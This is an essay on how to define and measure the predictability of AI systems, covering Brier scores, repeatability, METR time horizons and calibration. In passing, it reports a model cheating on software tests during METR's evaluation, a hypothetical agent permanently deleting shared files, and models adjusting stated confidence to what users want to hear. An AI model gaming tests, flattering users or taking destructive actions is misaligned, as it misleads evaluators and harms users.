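# How Predictable Is Predictable Enough? The Missing Standard for AI Systems

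## What it means to call an AI system predictable

Predictability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which someone can know in advance how the use of an AI system will turn out. Researchers, legislators and military planners all ask for it, largely because they cannot get a guarantee of correctness. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and no engineer can prove that every answer from a general-purpose system will be right. People can still hope to anticipate failures. A motorist who knows that a self-driving car drives badly in fog can take the wheel before reaching it. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares et al., 2026) argues that a human driver who cannot recognise the hard conditions early enough may even make things worse, because an uninformed supervisor gives everyone a false sense of security.

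That general idea is widely accepted, but the details are harder to settle. Consider two imaginary delivery robots. The daylight robot completes every delivery by day and fails every one after dark. Three in ten deliveries fall after dark, so it fails 30% of the time. The erratic robot fails only 10% of the time, but its failures follow no pattern of hour, weather or route. The erratic robot has the better failure rate, but is it more predictable?

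A dispatcher with a clock will find the daylight robot more predictable, because she knows how each delivery will end before she sends it out. With the erratic robot, she can never be more than 90% sure. A customer who doesn't know when his parcel will leave the depot will find the daylight robot harder to predict, because he can be only 70% sure of his parcel, compared with 90% for the erratic robot. An accountant who only needs the total number of failed deliveries can forecast both robots well. Over 1,000 deliveries, the erratic robot will fail about 100 times, and chance alone will seldom push the total below 80 or above 120. Calling a robot "predictable" therefore means little without specifying the outcome and the predictor, meaning whoever or whatever makes the forecast.

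### The definitions in circulation

Writers on the subject differ on what is predicted and who predicts it. Zhou and colleagues, who propose "Predictable AI" as a research field, define predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate "validity indicators". These are measurable results of using a system, chiefly performance and safety, but also fairness, energy consumption and response time. For a driverless car, the indicator might be safe arrival, predicted before the passengers set off. The predictor can be a person, the AI system itself, or an assessor, which is a separate program trained on records of past successes and failures.

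The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) has a separate clause on predictability, which refers to a system's output where Zhou and colleagues refer to the result. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the responsible ISO/IEC group, reproduces the clause's definition of predictability as a property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The standard adapted this wording from a 2019 technical report, in which the assumptions were about personal data and how a system processes them.

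In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability more broadly, as how well someone can tell beforehand what a system will do. The forecast must cover both correct and incorrect outcomes, and the test is whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome at the time of deployment. They add that even a system free of design errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.

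*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines predictability most plainly: "AI should do what we expect it to do". It pairs this with understandability, the requirement that the system act for reasons people can understand.

The most recent definition makes the system itself the predictor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) deals with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It sums up predictability with the question "Can the system recognize when it is likely to fail?"

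Anyone who tried to turn these sentences into tests would end up running different experiments.

| Definition | Outcome to foresee | Predictor | What a test would compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Success, safety or another named indicator | A person, the system itself or an assessor | Forecasts with results |
| ISO/IEC | The output | Stakeholders | Stakeholders' assumptions with actual outputs |
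| Taddeo and colleagues | Whatever the system does, right or wrong | Not fixed; the forecast dates from deployment | What people foresaw at deployment with what followed |
| Holland Michel | Behaviour | "We", the people who rely on the system | People's expectations with behaviour |
| *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | The system's own failures | The system itself | The system's own warnings with its failures |

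The experiments can give different results for the same machine. Suppose the daylight robot has a confidence display that always reads 70%. The robot fails the self-recognition test completely, even though everyone at the depot knows exactly when its deliveries will fail. If an engineer made the display drop to zero at dusk, the robot would pass the test, but its deliveries would turn out the same.

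Output and result also come apart. A language model that writes wedding invitations is useful partly because nobody can guess the text beforehand. Zhou and colleagues accept this and see no loss in it, since the couple only need to know that the invitation will be good. Under a strict reading of the ISO/IEC wording the same model is unpredictable. (A looser reading, on which "assumptions about the output" includes the assumption that it will be good, rescues the model and leaves the definition much vaguer.)

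The deepest disagreement concerns outcomes that nobody thought to list. A third robot might deliver every parcel on time by cutting through private gardens. If the indicator is delivery, its record is perfectly predictable. For Taddeo and colleagues, the robot exemplifies the problem, because it did what it had to do in a way that no one foresaw. Zhou and colleagues could add trespass to the indicators, but someone has to think of it first. They defend the narrower target on practical grounds. Full behaviour depends on the movements of other cars and pedestrians, and often on randomness inside the system, so no one can forecast every action. A coarse indicator such as safe arrival depends less on these factors. They say that one can pick indicators that are easier to predict, but they also warn against a biased search through variables until some prove predictable. Both remarks are right,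 and together they mean that a claim of predictability is only as good as the list of outcomes it is based on.

A smaller difficulty is that a system can do what people expect without doing what they intend, like a missile that everyone knows will miss. Article 36, a group that works on weapons policy, asks in a podcast episode on predictability whether weapons with autonomous functions will do what people *intend*, which requires correct behaviour as well as foresight. Definitions also differ on when the prediction must be made. Zhou and colleagues allow forecasts made after the system has produced an output but before anyone uses it, as when a filter checks a chatbot's answer. Such a filter would not help a commander who has to judge the system on the day of deployment.

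### What predictability is not

Accuracy measures how often a system succeeds, but not on which occasions. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. For two of the cars, a single feature of the journey, how winding or how foggy the road is, largely determines the result. For two more, predicting the result requires both features. For the last two, neither feature helps much, at least in any simple combination. These differences don't show up in the 62.5% average. Zhou and colleagues also imagine a program that routes complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one. It is useless, but exactly as predictable as a program that always picks the right one. So nobody should want predictability on its own, and Zhou and colleagues claim only that the more predictable system is preferable when all else is equal.

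An AI system can be predictable without being robust. ISO/IEC defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. A robot that works only in daylight lacks that ability, but its dispatcher can still predict when it will fail. Predictability also differs from explainability, which concerns the reasons for a result. People usually want those reasons after something has gone wrong, whereas a forecast has to come beforehand and can be good without giving any reasons.

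Sources disagree about how to classify predictability. ISO/IEC lists it under trustworthiness, alongside reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats it as a part of reliability. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, places both predictability and reliability under transparency. The disagreement matters because terminology is a necessary basis for technical standards, as the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* observes. An engineer who considers predictability a kind of transparency will test documents, while another engineer would test forecasts.

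### Scoring a forecast

Most attempts to measure predictability start from a probability forecast, which is a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that a stated outcome will occur. For example, a forecast might give a delivery a 0.9 chance of succeeding. A single delivery can hardly prove that forecast wrong, so an evaluator needs many forecasts and a rule for grading them.

The Brier score is one such rule. Code each outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not, take the gap between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

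B = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast for each toss is 0.7. Zhou and colleagues calculate the average squared gap between this forecast and the outcome. The squared gap is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on the 70% of tosses that land heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on the other 30%, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of heads cannot get this average down to 0.

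A little algebra shows where the 0.21 comes from. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. The Brier score therefore rewards honesty, because no other forecast does better on average than the true probability. Someone who always calls heads with full certainty scores 0.30 on this coin, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The second term depends only on the coin, so no forecaster can reduce it. Statisticians call the uncertainty behind it aleatoric. They use the term epistemic for uncertainty that more information or a better model would remove.

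The two are easy to confuse, as the robots show. A customer who knows only that the daylight robot succeeds on 70% of its deliveries will forecast 0.7 every time and score 0.21, the same as with the coin. The timetable would lower his score for the robot to 0, but no timetable would help with the coin. Only someone who looks for a better predictor will find out which kind of uncertainty a score of 0.21 reflects.

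Which robot scores better also depends on who is forecasting. The dispatcher scores 0 on the daylight robot and 0.09 on the erratic one (0.9 × 0.1), while the customer without a timetable scores 0.21 and 0.09, which reverses the ranking. A low Brier score can mean that the forecaster can tell which deliveries will fail, or only that few of them fail. Scoring 0.09 on the erratic robot takes no insight into any particular delivery, and if a robot failed at random once in a hundred deliveries, its forecaster would score about 0.01 simply because failures are rare.

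The accountant wanted an average over many deliveries, while the dispatcher wanted a forecast for each one. Engineers have long worked with figures of the accountant's kind, such as the mean time between bugs or the average error rate, but Zhou and colleagues argue that these are no longer enough for general-purpose AI. Anyone with a sound forecast for every delivery can add them up to get the total, but nobody can tell from a total of 100 failures which parcels will go astray. The total is therefore of limited use to someone deciding whether to trust the machine with the next task.

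### Two gaps: the measure and the level

A reader who accepts all of this arithmetic still needs an agreed measure, which specifies the outcome, the predictor and the score. They also need an agreed level on that measure at which a system is predictable enough for a given use. People can agree on the measure but not the level. For example, a courier firm and its insurer might both accept the dispatcher's Brier score for single deliveries but disagree about whether 0.09 is low enough for carrying medicines.

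UNIDIR described both gaps in *Mystery Machines*, its September 2020 announcement of Holland Michel's study. It noted "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable, and too little clarity on how to measure or enforce appropriate thresholds. Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate for AI weapons "in any given instance of use", which assumes that the answer will vary from one use to the next. Two years later, Taddeo and colleagues were still calling for standards and certification schemes to assess predictability. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues listed how to identify when a system is "predictable enough" as an open challenge. Their formal definition includes a minimum level of success and a maximum forecasting error, but leaves the user to set both.

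Experts from many countries agreed on the ISO/IEC definition of predictability, which became a European standard in June 2023, according to the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023). A shared definition therefore exists, but it gives no unit for "reliable assumptions" and does not fix how reliable they must be or which stakeholders must be able to make them. The group's working page, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, charts some twenty published or draft standards against the properties that each defines or gives guidance on. The row for predictability has one entry, the code for guidance followed by a question mark, and the row for calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies) is empty. The chart is an unfinished draft that omits even the definition printed below it, so it is weak evidence, but it does not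 reveal a measure that others have overlooked.

There are already enough scores. The Brier score, for example, is well defined and anyone can compute it. The remaining measurement problem is the lack of agreement about which inputs to use.

Some people doubt that predictability should be defined technically. When an interviewer asked Richard Moyes of Article 36 to explain the term, he declined to define it "in some sort of technical way" and began with the human users who are responsible for using a system appropriately. That is a reasonable starting point, and it establishes that the user is the one making predictions, but it leaves open how often the user's predictions may be wrong.

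Taddeo and colleagues come closest to saying how much risk is acceptable. They suggest adapting a principle from risk management under which a risk must be "as low as reasonably practical", though they grant that it would not be enough alone. They also hold that the acceptable risk falls as the impact of the decisions rises. A defence ministry could infer from this that software that helps select targets needs a stricter limit than software that translates press reports, but it could not infer a figure for either.

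## Average accuracy and repeatability as the standard

The success rate is the obvious figure to consider first. A rule could declare a system predictable enough once testers had measured a high success rate, say 99.9%. Such a rule would be easy to apply, because developers already publish success rates, and there is a respectable argument for it.

### When a high success rate is enough

A forecaster who knows only a system's success rate p should forecast p every time. Her Brier score will then average p(1 − p), whether or not the failures follow a pattern.

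| Success rate | Brier score of always forecasting that rate |
|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0.234 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

A better forecaster can still improve the score at 90%, but hardly at all at 99.9%, where even perfect foresight would improve it by only 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which the same arithmetic appears. Researchers tried to predict which AI agents would succeed at which navigation tasks in the AnimalAI Olympics competition. Always predicting the more common result with full certainty scored 0.453, the share of predictions that were wrong. Always predicting the overall success rate scored 0.248, which equals 0.453 × 0.547. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and a trained model that also used all the features of each task reached 0.148. Knowing each agent's average therefore reduced the error more than twice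 as much as adding the task features did. Averages can be quite informative, at least where the agents differ a lot in skill.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* considers the objection that predictability needs no separate standard, because engineers will achieve it by raising accuracy. A system that always succeeds is perfectly repeatable, and it can state its confidence correctly by claiming certainty every time. The paper compares this with an argument about fairness, that a classifier that makes no mistakes cannot make more of them about one group than another. It accepts the objection at 100% accuracy but calls it "practically vacuous" below that, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests and researchers keep building harder ones.

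That reply understates the objection. The table shows that the simplest forecast becomes excellent before accuracy reaches 100%. Harder tests, such as research mathematics, are also irrelevant to a firm that only wants a model to sort invoices. The better replies concern changed conditions and the severity of the remaining failures.

A success rate describes performance only on the tasks and under the conditions used to measure it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of a travel agent program that books the right flight when a customer asks for "Friday morning" but the wrong one when a colleague writes "Friday AM". The researchers measured this weakness by rewording each task without changing its meaning and dividing the new accuracy by the old. They also made tools fail on purpose. Most of the 15 models tested coped well with the broken tools, but many lost accuracy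 when the wording changed. A firm that measured a 99.9% success rate on its own neatly written requests would therefore not know what rate to expect on its customers' requests.

On severity, the same paper compares two hypothetical file-management agents that each succeed at 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Anyone who forecasts a 0.8 chance of success would get the same Brier score for both. Aviation authorities address this problem by sorting failures into classes, from minor to catastrophic, and setting different rates for them. The worst failures must be the rarest, with a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

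The rule at the start of this section also depends on testers knowing the success rate. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. The tester also needs a trustworthy answer key. When researchers checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used simulation of customer service, they found errors in 24 of them. A test with that many errors could not establish a success rate of 90%, let alone 99.9%.

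So the redundancy argument works when the job is narrow, conditions are stable, failures do little harm, and the test is large and clean. Some uses of AI meet these conditions, but most of the uses that worry legislators don't.

### Six cars with the same average

At lower success rates, always forecasting the average success rate gives a poor score, and whether anyone can do better depends on the system. Zhou and colleagues imagine six cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. Forecasting a 0.625 chance of success for every journey scores 0.234 on each car.

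Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest average score that any predictor from a chosen family can reach. For the cars, they choose logistic functions, which are S-shaped curves that turn a measurement such as fogginess into a probability. Such a function predicts car B well from the fog alone. It barely helps predict car E, even when it uses both the fog and the bends in the road, though a more complicated function might find a pattern, if there is one.

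A standard would admit all six cars if it required an average of 60%, and none if it required 65%. Yet a fleet manager could use car B on clear days and keep it in the garage in fog, while she has no comparable rule for car E. The AnimalAI competition had a real pair of entrants like this. Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a buyer who weighs both qualities might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

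Car E may be truly erratic, or its failures may depend on something that nobody measured, such as the angle of the sun. Sending it on the same journey twice is a simple way to start finding out.

### Running the same task again

Repeatability is whether a system gives the same result when it runs the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If five customers in the same position got those results, the two who were refused would have good reason to complain.

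Researchers often summarise repeated runs with two figures. Pass@k is the share of tasks the system solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. The gap between them can be large. There is no gap for an agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20, but the gap widens as k grows for an agent that has an independent 80% chance on every task in each run.

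| | Steady agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Repeatability score | 1 | 0.36 |
| Brier score of always forecasting 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Best Brier score anyone could reach | 0 | 0.16 |

The repeatability score in the table comes from the same paper, which calls it outcome consistency. If p is the success rate on one task over repeated runs, the score for that task is

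(2p − 1)²

and the system's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, because the last result gives no hint of the next one. At p = 0.8 the score is 0.36, and at p = 1 it is 1.

Multiplying out the bracket gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the score falls as p(1 − p) rises. The same quantity also appears in the Brier score of always forecasting the average success rate for a set of tasks, which splits exactly into two parts. The first is the mean of p(1 − p) over the individual tasks, which remains even for a forecaster who knows the chance of success on every task. The second is the variance of those chances from task to task, which a better forecaster could remove. The patchy agent's 0.16 comes entirely from the first part, and the steady agent's comes entirely from the second. A repeatability test therefore shows how much of the error better forecasts could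 remove. It does not show how to make those forecasts, because the steady agent's 20 failures may still have nothing in common that a user could spot beforehand.

When the runs are few, the test makes erratic systems look steadier than they are. The researchers ran each task five times, and five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. A task with a true success rate of one half can therefore never score 0, and its score will average 0.2. This bias makes it more striking that the paper found low repeatability in all the models it tested. Deliberate randomness cannot fully explain that result. Language models normally pick each word partly by chance, but the researchers switched this off wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remains because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a server is handling.

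The paper also measures whether a system reaches its results in the same way. One score compares the mix of actions across runs, another compares their order, and a third compares the resources used, such as time and money. An agent that needs 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on the next may succeed both times, but it is hard to budget for. Some users will not want this consistency. For example, a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use. The paper lets users drop or reweight the scores that conflict with their purpose.

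Repeatability has a larger defect as a standard. The formula gives a score of 1 at both p = 1 and p = 0, so a system that fails every task in every run is perfectly repeatable. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. If the chatbot had given every customer the same wrong answer, it would have scored 1 for repeatability. Adding a minimum success rate would exclude the system that always fails, but it would still admit the steady agent with 20 failures that nobody predicts.

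### Task length and the 50% line

A forecaster can start to improve on the average by using a single feature of the task, as with the fog for car B. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert takes to do the task. The resulting measure, the time horizon, is now one of the best-known statistics in AI.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI agent then attempts each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

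chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

where t is the human time and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this quantity as the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of a task and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

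The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. (METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.) Those two points fix the curve, with s at about 0.8, which gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% success and about half a minute at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation rather than a measurement, but it shows how far the headline number is from the sort of reliability that a regulator might have in mind.

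*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responds to METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026 and placed at 16 hours or more at the 50% level. Marcus's central complaint is that a 50% bar does not address reliable performance at all. He adds that results are much lower on the 80% version of the chart and that there are no data for 95% or 99%.

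METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar. METR may well be right about the growth, but a user who needs 99% reliability also has to know how long that horizon is now.

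Even the 50% figure has become hard to measure. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, but it is running out of tasks that are too hard for the strongest models. Only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimate of 12 hours, and *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

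METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The second half of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

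Task length is also a weaker predictor than the smooth curve suggests. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who used only length would predict roughly 0.5 for every task and score 0.25. One who knew each task's success rate would score 0 on two-thirds of the tasks and at most 0.25 on the others, or at most about 0.08 overall. The true gap is probably smaller, because METR now runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate will more often than not succeed on all six. Still, near the horizon, most of what a good forecaster could know about GPT-5's chance of success is unrelated to task length.

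A time horizon may not hold when conditions change. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are not fully specified. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds, citing METR's own list of limitations, that very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, so the result barely reflects how severe failures are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends looked similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model's horizon on software tasks therefore cannot be used to estimate the length of legal or medical tasks it can handle.

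### Forecasting the next model's average

An average is also the natural thing to forecast before a system is built. Training a large language model is extremely expensive, so a company wants to know roughly how good the model will be before paying for it.

Such forecasts rely on a regularity called a scaling law. Zhou and colleagues trace it to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that a model's test loss (a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text) falls as a power law with the amount of computation, data and parameters used in training. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then every tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about 11%. The results form a straight line on logarithmic axes, and forecasters extend that line to a model they have not yet built.

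Customers pay for success at tasks rather than low test loss. Forecasting benchmark scores therefore requires the further step of predicting success from loss, and Zhou and colleagues note that language models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody expected. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) observes that models now master new tests so quickly that nobody can forecast scores for 2027, because tests hard enough for that year's models do not exist yet. Scores on one test are also little help in predicting scores on another. In 2013 a forecaster could have estimated the speech-recognition scores of 2015, but she could not have used that trend to predict that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

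METR's time horizon addressed this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Its trend is plotted against calendar time rather than computing power, but extrapolating it presents the same difficulty. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months since 2024. OpenAI's o3 then had a horizon of about 110 minutes. After two more years, the horizon would be about 20 hours at the slower rate and nearly 120 hours at the faster one. Each rate fitted part of the record, so the forecast depended mostly on which part the forecaster trusted.

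Forecasts based on computing power alone can underestimate AI progress. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) summarises what METR found in eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. As of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind that attribution, so outsiders can't check it. But if METR is right that extra computing power was not the cause, a forecast based on computing power alone would have been too low.

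Other forecasts have overestimated progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI released about its own work. At 80% success, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which in his view has not published enough detail, so his finding and METR's concern different companies as well as different tasks, and they need not conflict. Scores on tidy tests can rise faster than computing power would suggest while performance on untidy work lags behind both, so accurate forecasts of that performance require records of the work itself.

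## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches results

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's average performance, a user would not know whether it will get a particular task right. The system might be able to help by giving each answer a probability of being right. If those probabilities were reliable, the user could act on the likely answers and check the others. Calibration is the usual test of such probabilities. A system is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

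### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate before choosing. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which is a crude measure of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Long answers score lower than short ones simply because they contain more tokens. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", also divide the probability among them, so each looks doubtful. One remedy is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the single token "True" as the measure of confidence.

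Many commercial providers don't release token probabilities, but anyone can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look certain. The method is also hard to apply to agents, because it is often unclear whether two actions are the same. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same record, and that the same command may have a different effect once the database has changed.

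The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for a number. This works with any model, but Lin and colleagues report that the numbers tend to be high and round, and that they can shift with what the user seems to want to hear. The model also generates the number the same way it generates the answer, so the number need not reflect what happened inside the model. The numbers might still match the model's success rates, which researchers can test.

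It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before the model starts thinking, which concerns whether it can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on six attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, the best possible forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Afterwards, the answer is either right or wrong, and a reviewer able to check it would score a perfect 0. Confidence after the attempt can therefore be much more accurate, but it comes too late to help a user decide whether to start or to prevent any harm done along the way.

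### Computing the calibration error

The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the mean confidence in each bin with the success rate there, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Take 50 imaginary answers.

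| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Success rate | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

In the top row, ten answers came with 90% confidence and seven were right, so the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Those ten answers are a fifth of the total, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The three rows' contributions add up to an ECE of 0.10.

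The ECE depends on how the evaluator bins the answers. If all 50 go in one bin, the mean confidence is 66% and the success rate is 60%, so the ECE drops to 0.06. It drops because the system's overconfidence in the upper rows partly cancels its underconfidence in the bottom one. Evaluators also disagree about whether bins should span equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of answers. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which choices like these changed which method ranked best.

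Small samples inflate the measured error. A perfectly calibrated system that gives ten answers at 90% confidence gets exactly nine right only about 39% of the time, and any other result adds to the error because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. The average gap in such a bin is about 0.07. The same system gets seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the top row of the table is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

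### Calibrated but uninformative

A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Similarly, the daylight robot's display always shows 70%, which is perfectly calibrated over the year but doesn't show which deliveries will fail.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures, usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The display that always reads 70% scores 0.5, the same as chance. A display that reads 20% by day and 10% by night would score a perfect 1, because every success gets a higher number than every failure, but it would be poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.59.

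The 30 correct and 20 wrong answers in the table above make 600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 227 pairs and the same confidence in 216. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (227 + 108)/600, or about 0.56, which is barely better than chance. The Brier score of these answers is 0.25. Forecasting the overall success rate of 60% for every answer would have scored 0.24, which is slightly better.

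Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC. Anyone with a record of past results can relabel the confidence, changing "90%" to "70%" if answers with that label were right 70% of the time. Platt scaling, a common method, does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the past results. But relabelling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve the AUROC.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex to estimate how likely the same model's programming work was to be correct. Its estimates had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling, which adjusts estimates using a curve fitted to observed results, cut the ECE to 0.01 but made the reviewer no better at telling good work from bad. Because the reviewer discriminated so poorly, the curve must have moved most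 estimates close to the model's average success rate. A rule requiring an ECE below 0.05 would have rejected the original estimates and passed the adjusted ones.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The broadest recent test of these properties in agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They faced two benchmarks:

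- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest six or more. The final answer must match the answer key. People typically score above 90%.
- The airline part of τ-bench simulates customers who want to change, cancel or book flights. An agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers used the 26 tasks that had survived an earlier check for errors.

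Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 14,325 runs, not counting those with reworded instructions or deliberate faults. After each run, the researchers gave the agent the full record of its work and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They asked it to consider, among other things, whether it had encountered errors and whether the task was ambiguous. They defined 0 to 20 as "likely incorrect" and 81 to 100 as "highly certain". If the reply contained no usable number, the software estimated one from the errors during the run.

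The paper defends self-report as the only method available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces. This claim is too strong, because users can also estimate confidence by comparing repeated answers. That requires only the text, and the researchers already had five runs of every task to compare. Self-report is still a sensible method to test because it is the easiest one for an ordinary user.

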